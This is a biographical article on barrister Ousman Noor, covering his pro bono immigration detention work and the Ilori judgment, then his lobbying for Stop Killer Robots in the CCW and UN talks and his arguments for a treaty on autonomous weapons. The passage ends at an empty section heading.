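# Ousman Noor: from immigration detention law to government relations at Stop Killer Robots

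## Legal training and work for people in immigration detention

Ousman Noor is a British barrister who represented people in immigration detention in London and later lobbied governments for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets without further human intervention. Noor joined the bar in 2010. In 2014 he founded a charity, the Habeas Corpus Project, to challenge unlawful detention free of charge. After it closed, he opened a small paid practice in the autumn of 2017 and taught part-time at SOAS, a college of the University of London. In 2020 he became Government Relations Manager of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, and he lost that post in 2023. The barristers' regulator later brought disciplinary charges against him over a social media post. A tribunal dismissed them after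 a hearing in September 2026, according to BTAS, the service that runs such tribunals.

A barrister is a lawyer in England and Wales who specialises in advising on cases and arguing them in court. Solicitors, the other main branch of the profession, usually deal with the client and prepare the case. The Bar Standards Board (BSB) regulates barristers and some specialised legal businesses. It can bring charges of professional misconduct, which independent tribunals decide (Bar Standards Board, 2024).

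Immigration detention means holding a person under immigration powers, without a criminal sentence, while their case or their removal from the country is pending. It requires no trial or court order. In 2018 the Bar Council, which represents barristers, said that about 30,000 people entered detention in the UK each year, with no upper limit on how long they could be held. A detainee who thinks the Home Office (the interior ministry) is acting unlawfully can apply for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. In a detention case, this can lead to release, damages, or both.

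### Training and early practice

Noor has a law degree from SOAS and an MSc from the University of Oxford, according to *Lawyers Under Siege* (Noor, 2025), the appeal that raised money for his disciplinary defence. The MSc was in social anthropology, according to a biographical note accompanying a 2023 interview with him, published by RSIL, a Pakistani institute for international law. He belongs to Lincoln's Inn, one of the four societies that admit barristers to the profession. The Law Gazette dates his admission to 2010.

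He did his pupillage, the supervised practical training for new barristers, at Garden Court Chambers in London, where self-employed barristers share offices. According to RSIL's note, he practised law in London for ten years, which fits the gap between 2010 and his move to Stop Killer Robots. He may have practised for slightly less time, since he said in September 2015 that he had entered the profession four years earlier.

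He made that remark to the legal news site Legal Futures, which asked him for its article *BSB-regulated entities reach 32, with pro bono and solicitor-run start-ups* why he had not chosen a more lucrative career. He answered that he had come into the profession to do detention work but had found, as a pupil, that he could not survive on the fees from legal aid, the public funding for people who cannot afford a lawyer. As he saw it, he could leave the field and give up his reasons for becoming a barrister, or he could "ignore the aspiration to make money and focus on making an impact". He gave the Law Gazette much the same explanation that month, adding that he had not appreciated "how crippled this area would be because of cuts to legal aid". He reasoned that if legal aid would not pay and the need was still there, he could only do the work pro bono, without a fee.

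### The Habeas Corpus Project

Noor founded the Habeas Corpus Project in July 2014, naming it after the old legal remedy by which a court makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. The charity's clients could not pay for a lawyer and had failed to get help through legal aid. The Charity Commission's entry, *Habeas Corpus Project*, lists bail applications, High Court claims and requests for temporary admission, which allowed a person to live outside detention while the Home Office dealt with their case. The charity also trained lawyers and non-lawyers in how to bring claims for unlawful detention.

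For its first year the project was a charity, and Noor, a barrister, conducted its court cases in his own name. The Bar Standards Board (BSB) had gained the power to authorise businesses as well as individual barristers in April 2015. In September it authorised the project, one of 32 entities with that status at the time, which allowed it to conduct litigation itself. Noor told the Law Gazette that this would make it easier to bring in more barristers. The pro bono unit of DLA Piper, a large international law firm, agreed to lend solicitors. "Just today we received 10 new clients," he told Legal Futures. That same month he had narrowly kept the project open by crowdfunding a little over £3,000.

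The project ran a free advice clinic at Yarl's Wood Immigration Removal Centre. In November 2015, the centre refused entry to six volunteer solicitors who had come to advise women there. The project complained to the Home Office with the help of its local MP, Keir Starmer, and received a partial apology. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, who examines complaints against government departments, was still investigating when the project closed, according to Legal Futures' *BSB-regulated pro bono charity folds due to lack of cash*.

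In the project's first annual report, covering 2014-15, Noor wrote that it had assisted over 100 detainees and secured the release of 20. The Bar Council later stated that the project had advised and represented more than 250 people between 2015 and 2017. Most of that work must have been done in 2015 and 2016, because the project stopped taking cases on 9 December 2016. The 20 releases are hard to turn into a success rate, because "assisted" could mean anything from a conversation at a clinic to a High Court claim. The project also aimed to represent people whom legal aid providers had turned down, so it probably had a larger share of difficult cases than an ordinary practice.

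The accounts show fairly clearly how the money ran out. In the year to December 2015, the charity took in about £21,900 and spent £11,180. The following year, income rose to £37,100 but spending quadrupled to £44,750, leaving a surplus of only about £3,000 over the two years. None of the income in either year came from government grants or contracts. Donations were still growing when the charity closed, but the cost of the work was growing much faster.

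Noor gave Legal Futures two reasons for the closure in early 2017: "lack of funding and exhaustion on my part". The BSB authorisation had ended on 9 December 2016, fifteen months after it began. The charity continued until August 2017 under Charity Commission supervision.

### Open Counsel and the students at SOAS

In an interview later in 2017 for Legal Futures' *Asylum and detention specialist sets up BSB firm and law student project*, he explained more fully why he had stopped. He said he was "very frustrated by the lack of support for access to justice" and upset that others were making too little effort to find lawyers for detainees. Conditions in detention were getting worse while his workload grew. He had decided he could not continue "if I was to avoid my own descent into trauma".

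Noor continued to work in detention law at his new firm, Open Counsel, which traded as King's Cross Barristers from an office a few minutes from the station and did much of the same immigration work for paying clients. Legal Futures reported that he had set it up "last month", in an article that also mentions the charity's end in August 2017 and a student project begun the week before, which puts the firm's start in the autumn of that year. Most of its work was in immigration, detention and asylum, but it also took family, property, contract and motoring cases, which presumably helped to fund the rest. Noor had a caseworker and a secretary, and planned to recruit a solicitor in January. He kept the firm under the BSB rather than the solicitors' regulator because he was a barrister and it made sense to him to stay with his own regulator.

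Noor taught a module on immigration and asylum law one day a week at SOAS, where his staff page, *Ousman Noor*, lists him as a Senior Teaching Fellow in the School of Law, Gender and Media. He had 30 students, most studying law and some studying human rights. The charity had tried to fill a gap in legal help for detainees, and he had his students work on the same problem by helping detainees apply for exceptional case funding, a form of legal aid for cases that the ordinary scheme does not cover. Few applications succeeded. Noor said "you need a lawyer to get a lawyer", and he thought the application process itself was part of the reason for the low success rate.

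The cases came from the charity Bail for Immigration Detainees, which said it could refer four a week. Noor agreed to take one a week until the students could manage more. He said some students might have to visit clients in prison, because the authorities were still holding some people there after their sentences had expired, and they might have no access to a phone. Legal Futures understood the project to be the first of its kind. Noor said that working with the university meant he no longer felt "completely isolated". By early 2018 he was hoping to establish an asylum and immigration law centre within SOAS, according to the Bar Council.

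### The Ilori case

The best-documented case from Noor's detention practice is *R (Ilori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* [2017] EWHC 3355 (Admin), which began with a client of the Habeas Corpus Project and continued for a year after the project ended. Mr Ilori, a Nigerian national, went into immigration detention on 22 February 2016. According to the Bar Council, he had no criminal convictions, he had a wife and child in the UK, and the Home Office was considering his asylum claim. He asked the project for help after legal aid providers turned him down because they thought his case lacked merit.

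The High Court at first took the same view as the legal aid providers and ruled that Ilori's claim was "totally without merit". A claimant needs a judge's permission before a judicial review can go to a full hearing. If a judge refuses permission on paper, the claimant can normally ask for a hearing to reconsider the refusal. A ruling of "totally without merit" removes that right, leaving only an application to the Court of Appeal. Ilori's claim nevertheless went on to receive permission in part. Leigh-Ann Mulcahy QC gave judgment on it on 21 December 2017, according to the case summary *Ilori, Regina (on The Application of) v The Secretary of State*.

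By then the Home Office had removed Ilori to Nigeria, on 31 January 2017, so release was no longer at issue. Both sides also agreed that his detention had been lawful until 19 May 2016. The dispute concerned the eight months in between, and it turned on a doctor's report, as the extracts from the judgment in WNTV's *SSHD Not Entitled to Continue to Detain After Receiving Rule 35 Report* make clear. ("SSHD" is the Secretary of State for the Home Department, or Home Secretary.)

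Rule 35 of the Detention Centre Rules 2001 requires doctors at detention centres to report any detainee they are concerned may have been a victim of torture. The centre's manager must send a copy of the report to the Home Secretary without delay. Ilori's report was dated 18 May 2016, and the Home Secretary accepted it as independent evidence of injury "possibly attributable to torture". The Bar Council's statement went further, referring to independent medical evidence that he was a victim of torture. Ilori did not need to prove that he was a victim. *Medical Justice & Ors v SSHD, EHRC intervening*, a briefing on a related case by the solicitors' firm Bhatt Murphy, describes the threshold for such evidence as relatively modest.

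Once the evidence met that threshold, Chapter 55.10 of the Home Office's enforcement guidance applied. It listed groups of people, including those with independent evidence of torture, whom the department would normally consider suitable for detention "in only very exceptional circumstances". The Home Secretary had to show that such circumstances existed. According to Bhatt Murphy, the courts had held that a past criminal offence, liability to removal or a refusal to leave voluntarily would not be enough without something more.

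The Home Office replied to the doctor's report on 20 May and kept Ilori in detention because he attributed his injuries to a random act of violence by people who were not acting for a state, which it did not count as torture. The United Nations Convention against Torture limits the term to pain that a public official inflicts or at least consents to, but the High Court had already refused to read the detention policy that way in a 2013 case known as *EO*. Mr Justice Ouseley (2017) explains in *Medical Justice & Ors v Secretary of State for the Home Department* that the policy existed to protect people whom detention was especially likely to harm, and that the evidence in *EO* was that victims had much the same therapeutic needs whoever had hurt them. Under the *EO* definition, torture still meant severe pain inflicted intentionally for a purpose such as punishment, coercion or extracting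 information, but the person inflicting it could be anyone.

By the time of the judgment in Ilori's case, the Home Secretary accepted that the definition in the 20 May reply was invalid. Officials had relied on it to decide that Ilori was not a torture victim within the policy, so they never considered whether very exceptional circumstances justified holding him. His detention was therefore unlawful from 20 May.

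The Home Office had written two further responses, on 5 July and 4 August 2016, that did address the right test. In them, it concluded that very exceptional circumstances existed because Ilori was at high risk of absconding. Mulcahy found that the facts did not support a risk at that level. She also held that it was irrational to call his circumstances very exceptional when they were routine. Irrationality is a demanding standard in judicial review, since a judge cannot find an official's assessment irrational merely because she disagrees with it. This point was considerably harder for Noor to win than the one about the definition, which the other side had conceded.

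The Home Secretary argued that even if the detention was unlawful, Ilori should receive only nominal damages, a token sum that marks a breach of the law. She contended that he had lost nothing because officials would have detained him even if they had followed the policy correctly. She had to prove this, and Mulcahy held that she had not. The judge accepted that officials could reasonably differ over which circumstances were very exceptional, but found that none of the factors in the case could meet that description, singly or together. Ilori was therefore entitled to compensatory damages, which make good an actual loss, for the whole period from 20 May 2016 to 31 January 2017. The judge transferred the claim to the Queen's Bench Division of the High Court to assess the amount.

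Noor lost on exemplary damages, an additional award that punishes a defendant for especially bad conduct. Mulcahy remarked that he had raised them "belatedly". They were not in the original claim, he had not applied to add them, and he did not argue for them at the hearing. He was running the litigation as well as the advocacy, with no solicitor, so the omission was his own. It probably did not reduce his client's damages, because the judge said the argument would have failed on the facts anyway. Exemplary damages require oppressive, arbitrary or unconstitutional conduct, and in her view the Home Office's behaviour, though unlawful, did not come close to that.

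The judgment made little new law. The *EO* definition was four years old, and ten weeks earlier Ouseley had rejected a second Home Office attempt to narrow the meaning of torture in the *Medical Justice* case, which other lawyers had brought. Ilori's difficulty had been getting a court to apply existing rules after legal aid providers and then a judge had rejected his claim. Noor had charged him nothing, so the Home Office had no legal fees to repay. Noor instead obtained a pro bono costs order, which required the Home Office to pay the Access to Justice Foundation, a charity that distributes such money to law centres.

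## Government relations for Stop Killer Robots in Geneva and New York

In 2020 Noor went from arguing detention cases in London to lobbying diplomats for Stop Killer Robots. The coalition wants a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest to preserve "meaningful human control". It uses this term to mean that a person understands a weapon, and limits its targets, area and duration, well enough to answer for its use. The coalition formed in 2012 and launched publicly in 2013. It had 165 member organisations shortly after Noor joined and 253 by March 2024, the last month its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) covers.

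### Consensus in Geneva, majority votes in New York

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. A Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work, and the treaty's parties consider the group's reports at annual meetings and, every five years, at a review conference. They decide by consensus, which in practice lets any one of them block an outcome. If a state rejects a paragraph in a draft report, the others must weaken the report or go without one.

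In New York, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, can adopt a resolution by majority vote, so a few opponents cannot block it. A resolution does not legally bind states to new rules on weapons, but states can use one to commission a report, schedule talks or open treaty negotiations.

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) argues at length that the treaty talks should move out of the CCW because nearly ten years there had produced no tangible results. The drawback is that a treaty binds only the states that join it, and a majority negotiating elsewhere could write a strong treaty that neither Russia nor the United States signs. The CCW's consensus rule gives both countries a reason to keep attending the talks in Geneva.

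The rule decided the outcome of the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, during Noor's second year in the job. Most countries wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing this. In a press release titled *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*, Stop Killer Robots accused a minority including the US and Russia of using the rule to "hold the majority of states hostage".

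### A new post in 2020

Stop Killer Robots created the post of Government Relations Manager in 2020 and advertised it in *Job Opening* (2020), with a deadline of 27 July. The manager would build relations with governments, especially with diplomats and officials based in Geneva. The coalition hoped to gain more support for a treaty and more consistent policies among the governments that backed one. The manager would live in or near Geneva but work from home for at least the first six months.

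The post reported to the coalition's global coordinator at Human Rights Watch. Mary Wareham was the coordinator until March 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*. By 2023 the coordinator was Richard Moyes, who also led the humanitarian non-profit Article 36.

Noor had started by 21 September 2020, eight weeks after the deadline. He told Jaay (2025), for the sympathetic opinion piece *Ousman Noor on trial*, that he was "basically a lobbyist for disarmament". His reasons for applying are undocumented.

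### Speeches and press releases

On that September day he gave his first speech to the Group of Governmental Experts, at a session held partly online because of the pandemic. Stop Killer Robots published the speech as *Statement to the CCW GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2020). Its heading gives the year as 2019, evidently by mistake, since Noor calls 2020 "a year of many firsts". He urged states to achieve measurable progress by the December 2021 conference and warned that failure "would not bode well for the CCW's future".

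Noor told the delegates that the coalition had read every commentary and working paper that states had submitted to the CCW that year, including those missing from the UN's website. He pointed out that almost all the submissions drew attention to the principle on how humans and machines should interact, and he offered this as a basis for collective action. He was speaking for the coalition, so the speech is better evidence of its position than of his own thinking.

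The job as advertised centered on private contact with diplomats, which leaves less of a public trace than Noor's press releases. He signed *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots* (2022), a Stop Killer Robots release on the annual meeting of the CCW's parties on 16-18 November 2022. In it, he complained that a handful of states had used the formal session to propose largely irrelevant amendments to the expert group's report, with no discussion of its substance. Civil society, the UN's usual term for non-governmental groups such as his, was forced out at the same meeting.

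### The Hague and San José, February 2023

On 16 February 2023, the United States announced a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy at REAIM, a summit on military AI in The Hague. According to Gizmodo's *Stop Killer Robot calls the Pentagon’s directive ‘the most backwards position’* (2023), the declaration had 12 points and called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of AI systems. Noor attacked it on Twitter the same day as "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". In a statement quoted in the Gizmodo article, he called it "toxic" and advised states to "avoid it entirely".

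He gave fuller reasons in Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023). He said the declaration prohibited no weapons, not even those that target people or that no one can meaningfully control, and did not identify what limits the remaining systems needed. He also called it a significant step back from the US's position at the UN. The US had made a written proposal there with Australia, Canada, Japan, the UK and South Korea, recognising that some autonomous weapons must be prohibited and others regulated.

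That comparison is probably his best point, but he did not claim that the US had withdrawn the joint proposal, and a country can publish a voluntary code while still supporting stricter rules elsewhere. His tweet also went further than his article, which ranked the declaration "among the weakest" proposals by any state and grouped it with Russia's.

The following week he had a coalition event in Costa Rica. From 20 to 22 February, the coalition held its first in-person global meeting since the pandemic began, with 68 campaigners from 29 countries, according to SGI (2023), a Buddhist organisation that belongs to the coalition. The theme was "digital dehumanisation", the coalition's term for reducing people to data points and using that data to make decisions that harm them. Costa Rica's vice-minister of multilateral affairs, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, told campaigners at the closing session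 that "we cannot wait any longer" for a binding instrument, Human Rights Watch (2023) reported.

Costa Rica's government then hosted a separate conference on 23 and 24 February, organised with FUNPADEM, a non-governmental organisation. It was the first regional conference of governments on autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, counted 33 Latin American and Caribbean states there. The states adopted the Belén Communiqué, pledging to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument.

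Jacqulyn Kantack, a Harvard law student who attended the coalition's meeting, credited much of the progress on autonomous weapons to partnerships between campaigners and states. The coalition invited diplomats to its closing session. Costa Rica let campaigners make statements and sit on panels at the government conference, though the states produced the communiqué.

Less is known about what Noor did that week. According to Poulson (2023), in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots fired its government relations manager*, he had created a WhatsApp group for the coalition's event that included diplomats from Austria and four other countries. The group gives some idea of how he kept in touch with officials outside formal sessions.

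### The CCW "runs out of road"

The Group of Governmental Experts held its last meeting of 2023 from 15 to 19 May. Stop Killer Robots assessed the outcome in *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023), a press release without a byline that Poulson attributes to Noor. Much of it describes in detail how a draft report lost its content.

The chair, Ambassador Damico of Brazil, had circulated the draft before the meeting. It described what an autonomous weapons system is, set out prohibitions based on human control and listed requirements for regulating other systems, but it proposed no legal rules. Fifty-two states supported it in a joint statement, and others called it the minimum they could accept.

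After the formal session closed at 6pm on Thursday, the chair invited selected states to an informal meeting to settle the text. Informal talks continued all Friday without a recording or live stream. The chair reopened the formal session at 5.50pm, ten minutes before it was due to end, then returned to informal talks. Russia asked him to exclude civil society and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Many states objected, but the chair ruled that these observers must leave. The remaining delegates finished at 1am.

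The final report had no working description of an autonomous weapon. Its prohibitions amounted to a rule that states must not use a weapon incapable of lawful use, which the release calls "a meaningless tautology". The report recognised a need for control but did not explain what control requires.

Noor's release blames Russia and other states already investing in such weapons, but campaigners were shut out of the decisive sessions, so it cannot be a first-hand account of who removed which words. Comparing the draft with the final report can show what was removed, but not who asked for it. The release's account of the voting rule is better supported, because more than 90 states wanted negotiations on a treaty and the CCW's procedure gave them no way to outvote the rest. The release urged them to use forums "capable of moving forward" and pointed to the General Assembly session in October.

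He was more positive about the CCW in an interview with RSIL the following month. He said detailed policy discussions at its meetings had brought states much closer to agreement on the risks of autonomous weapons and the rules they required. He expected a General Assembly resolution that year and thought it "inevitable that negotiations will be launched soon". The resolution came within five months, but more than three years later, states have still not opened treaty negotiations.

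### Austria's resolution

Austria put forward the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2023. Noor was in New York from 8 to 14 October to lobby for it, according to his letter to the coalition's members, which Poulson published. Many others also lobbied for it. The coalition contacted representatives of 171 states directly and ran a publicity campaign, "Vote Against The Machine", which included light projections in Manhattan. The coalition's annual report does not divide the lobbying among its staff, so there is no way to tell how many votes Noor influenced.

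Accounts also differ on the coalition's role in the resolution. Poulson, who ran an organisation that had been a member of the coalition, wrote that the coalition had proposed it and Austria had introduced it. In its annual report, the coalition credited Austria and 43 co-sponsoring states with leading the effort and said it had worked closely with them to secure votes.

Noor received notice of dismissal on 27 October, days before the First Committee voted on the resolution. On 30 October Moyes told members that Noor had left the staff and that the vote was "fast approaching". The committee adopted the resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions.

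In the resolution, states recognised "serious challenges and concerns" about autonomy in weapons. They asked the UN Secretary-General to report in 2024 on governments' views, and they put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for that year. They did not open treaty negotiations. By the coalition's own count, 117 states supported negotiating a binding treaty in March 2024, so at least 47 of the 164 states that voted for the resolution had not taken that position.

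### The UN talks since 2023

Support in the General Assembly has stayed almost level since then. Stop Killer Robots reported that 161 states backed a second resolution in 2024, urging the Geneva expert group to finish its work, preferably before the end of 2025. States held two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025. In its *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (2025), the coalition told them that autonomous weapons were no longer a future problem, citing reports from Gaza and Ukraine of weapons with worrying levels of autonomy. On 29 October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

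In Geneva, the expert group held the final session of its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. By then 76 states supported starting negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), and 70 of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. The decision fell to the Seventh Review Conference in November, where the main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Halfway through the week, the coalition counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

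In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, gives the most detailed account of what happened next. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which usually mark disputed wording in UN drafts. On Friday the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Around 2am on Saturday, the text on the screen was an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30am, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

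The conference chair, Julien Thöni, announced that the 128 participating states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The deal did not settle whether future measures would be legally binding, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) supports Løvold's account on this point. States must also agree on the instrument by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it, as they could block a report when Noor was lobbying in Geneva.

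Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, much as Noor urged in his May 2023 release. The General Assembly could open treaty negotiations by a majority vote. But the 163 states behind the latest resolution might not all support that step, and the countries building the most advanced autonomous weapons might not take part.

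## His case for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Noor made his fullest public argument for a treaty in an interview with RSIL around June 2023, while he still worked for Stop Killer Robots. He says "we" through most of it. The definition and the rule he sets out were the coalition's policy, so the examples and the replies to objections are most likely to be his own. Articles he signed for the coalition in 2022 and 2023 add some details.

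### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Noor defines an autonomous weapon as one that processes sensor data to "select and engage targets with force" without human intervention. The weapon compares the data with a target profile that someone has set in advance, such as the shape and heat of a certain kind of vehicle, and fires if the two match. The user switches the weapon on but does not decide where, when or against what it applies force.

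A remote-controlled drone falls outside this definition. The South African law professor Christof Heyns (2017) points out that its operator may be half a world away but still presses the button that releases the missile. The definition also does not require artificial intelligence. A simple sensor and a fixed profile are enough, which is why Noor could say that such weapons had existed for decades.

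The Geneva talks are officially about "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Noor wanted to drop "lethal", and said that most states did too, because a weapon can break the law of war without killing anyone. It might be indiscriminate, meaning that its user cannot direct it at a specific military target, or it might cause superfluous injury, which is more suffering than any military purpose needs. The CCW already bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, which maim without killing. Noor told Poulson later that year that dropping the word was a major debate inside the coalition.

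### Two prohibitions, and limits on the rest

Noor's rule would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control or that target people directly. States could keep others, subject to regulation. In his February 2023 article for Stop Killer Robots on the US declaration, he proposed limits on how long a weapon operates, over what area and with how much force. He also wanted weapons to be predictable, understandable, explainable, reliable and traceable. In the interview, he added that users must be able to deactivate a weapon to prevent an unlawful attack, and that operators need enough training to know what would trigger it.

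He wanted these limits to be compulsory. The May 2023 release that Poulson attributes to him objected that the expert group's report let each state decide whether to limit targets, duration, area and scale. Stop Killer Robots said this arguably weakened existing law.

Both prohibitions predate Noor's time in the job. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argued for a ban on targeting people and stressed that this ban would not be enough by itself. The coalition was then campaigning for a pre-emptive ban on "fully autonomous weapons" (Stop Killer Robots, 2019), a phrase Noor used in his first Geneva speech. In 2023 he told RSIL that the coalition did not want to prohibit all autonomous weapons. The change may be mostly in wording, since the coalition's objection in 2019 was already to weapons without meaningful human control.

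Noor thought regulation alone would fail because, without prohibitions, there would be "no red line" and every autonomous weapon would potentially be permissible. This argument is less convincing for his ban on weapons that nobody can control than for his other ban, because a strict duty to keep meaningful human control would already stop armies from using such weapons. A separate ban would mainly add a reason not to build them.

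The ban on targeting people also covers some weapons that a duty of control might allow. One example is a South Korean sentry system on the border with North Korea. Jody Williams, a Nobel peace laureate and one of the coalition's founders, told the news site Firstpost that it could be switched to autonomous operation. The system stays in one place and monitors a known strip of land, and a trained soldier could supervise it. Noor's rule would still forbid its autonomous use against people.

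His reason was that killing people on the basis of their "biodata" without human control degrades human dignity. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the Permanent Council of the Organization of American States* gives a longer version of this argument, which is the coalition's argument about "digital dehumanisation". Noor also said such killing would be unlawful, but he did not say under which law. If he was right, the new ban would mostly remove doubt about an existing one.

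### The Phalanx gun

Noor's example of an acceptable autonomous weapon was the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships use as a last defence against missiles. It meets his definition because it can select an incoming missile and fire at it within seconds, with no human intervention. "We don't have a problem with these," he said.

His reasons were that the gun fires at missiles rather than people, and that the ship is generally in open water, away from civilians. He added that the crew uses the gun for a fixed time, that its range is limited, and that a trained supervisor watches over it. The crew can therefore know fairly well, before switching the gun on, what it will shoot at.

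Setting the gun to fire at people swimming towards the ship would break the rule immediately, however closely someone supervised it. Changes to place, duration or supervision are harder to judge. Noor described a weapon with no limits on its targets, operating time or force, deployed among civilians, and said it was "probably not being used with meaningful human control". Because he said only "probably" even in that case, it is unclear how many limits a state could relax before breaking the rule. Leaving a Phalanx on for a week might be acceptable in empty ocean, but probably not beside a busy airport, where the crew could not foresee everything that might fly into range.

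The supervisor probably matters less than Noor's list suggests. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for CCW delegates, Roff and Moyes (2016) reject the idea that a person has real control merely by pressing a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness". Someone with a few seconds per missile can hardly check each one. Most of the control over a Phalanx must come from what the crew decides beforehand and from the ability to switch it off.

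Noor also left the word "directly" unexplained. A weapon that targets tanks detects a vehicle but kills the people inside. In March 2025 the Geneva group was considering a text that would restrict use to objects that are "military objectives by nature". A tank is such an objective, so the restriction would not protect its crew. Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed the attempt to restrict use and asked for explicit rules on weapons that target people.

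### Machines without anger or fear

RSIL asked Noor about a passage in which Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, wrote that autonomous weapons would typically not act out of "revenge, panic, anger, spite, prejudice or fear". Heyns also said that they would not rape, and would not torture unless someone programmed them to. He was stating one side of the question, and had called for a moratorium on the weapons in 2013.

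The argument compares machines with real soldiers, who are often exhausted and frightened. If machines would kill fewer civilians than those soldiers do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Russia made a similar point in July 2022, praising autonomous weapons as "devoid of weakness inherent in human beings", according to *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* (2022), a Stop Killer Robots article that Noor signed. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller also challenges critiques that rest on machines not being human, including the claim that machines can never comply with the law of war because they lack human understanding and compassion.

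Noor replied that people would still be responsible for the killing, because they would have programmed the machine, though far from the time and place of the attack. He called the result "mechanical slaughter". He argued that machines would not stop people from raping other people, and that human failings would remain and could do far more damage, since someone could program a weapon to kill everyone of a certain ethnicity, gender or age in a particular place.

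This is a good answer about prejudice and planned atrocities, because target profiles come from people. Noor could have added that a massacre by soldiers needs many of them to obey, and a machine cannot refuse. But he did not really answer the point about panic and fear. A commander with lawful intentions may still lead frightened troops who shoot at the wrong car, and a machine might do better. That depends on how well it recognises what it sees. The UN and the Red Cross worry that such systems may be unable to tell a combatant from a wounded soldier, whom the law protects, according to Burkhalter (2026), in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*

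In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of combat better than humans do. Noor's appeal to dignity leads to the same position. It would require him to oppose a weapon that targets people even if it killed fewer civilians than soldiers would, a drawback he did not discuss.

### Weapons that already exist

RSIL then pointed to reports from 2021 of an autonomous attack and of a drone swarm in combat, and asked whether states should regulate the technology instead of prohibiting it. Armies that have bought these weapons and rely on them have little reason to give them up. Rules they find acceptable might protect some people, which a ban they ignore would not.

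Noor agreed that autonomous weapons already existed and said he wanted to ban only some of them. His answer corrects the mistaken idea that the coalition opposes every autonomous weapon, but the objection still applies if armies are already using the kinds he would ban. The coalition's statement to the Organization of American States lists three "systems of concern" already in use: the Kargu-2, the KUB-BLA and the LANIUS. A UN panel reported in 2021 that the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone that explodes on its target, had been used in Libya and programmed to attack without a data link to its operator.

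A drone's ability to attack without a link does not prove that it selected and struck a person by itself. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross had still not confirmed any battlefield use of autonomous weapons, according to AP's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). But Blanchard writes in a 2026 opinion piece, *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, that their use in the war in Ukraine is causing casualties daily. Such use is difficult to confirm partly because an observer who sees a drone strike cannot easily tell whether a person chose the target.

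States can still ban a weapon after armies have used it. Many banned anti-personnel mines after decades of use, although several have recently withdrawn from that treaty, as Burkhalter notes. Noor treated the spread of autonomous weapons as a reason to hurry, because they would be very hard to eliminate once mass production began. If he was right, this objection to his ban has grown stronger since 2023.

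### Weaker states and the spread of the technology

RSIL also asked whether autonomous weapons could be "the great leveller" between powerful and less powerful states. Blanchard, who is not arguing for the weapons, lists advantages that would matter to a small country under attack. The weapons can make up for a shortage of front-line troops and keep working when the link to an operator fails, and cheap ones are expendable. A ban would take these advantages from the small country without limiting its larger enemy's troops and aircraft.

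Noor accepted that the weapons could become a leveller if everyone had them, but he thought this would create the greatest security challenge the world had ever faced. An individual could attack children in a school, or an armed group could kill the women of a city. An assassin could program a weapon to wait outside someone's workplace. He allowed that the states now investing might gain a short-term advantage, but said no state would gain one in the long term "because the technology and software will be available everywhere".

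That last claim is too strong. Two armies with the same software can still differ in how many weapons they can build, how well their crews are trained and how good their defences are. A short-term advantage can also decide a war, and a country facing invasion might reasonably care about little else. And if the advantage did disappear as the technology spread, the strongest states would lose their lead, which is what supporters of the leveller argument hope for.

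His warning about armed groups and murderers is more persuasive, but a treaty binds states, and such people would ignore it. A treaty could still help by limiting mass production, leaving fewer weapons for others to buy, steal or copy. The main producers would have to join for that to work, and even then someone could build a crude version from a commercial drone.

Many weaker states do seem to want limits. Noor told RSIL that Pakistan had been the first country to call for a treaty. The year before, in an article he signed for Stop Killer Robots, *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022), he listed Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone among the sponsors of a joint proposal and said the group wanted binding rules. But few of the sponsors were fighting a stronger neighbour at the time, and a government in that position might choose differently.

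### The objection to "ban or bust"

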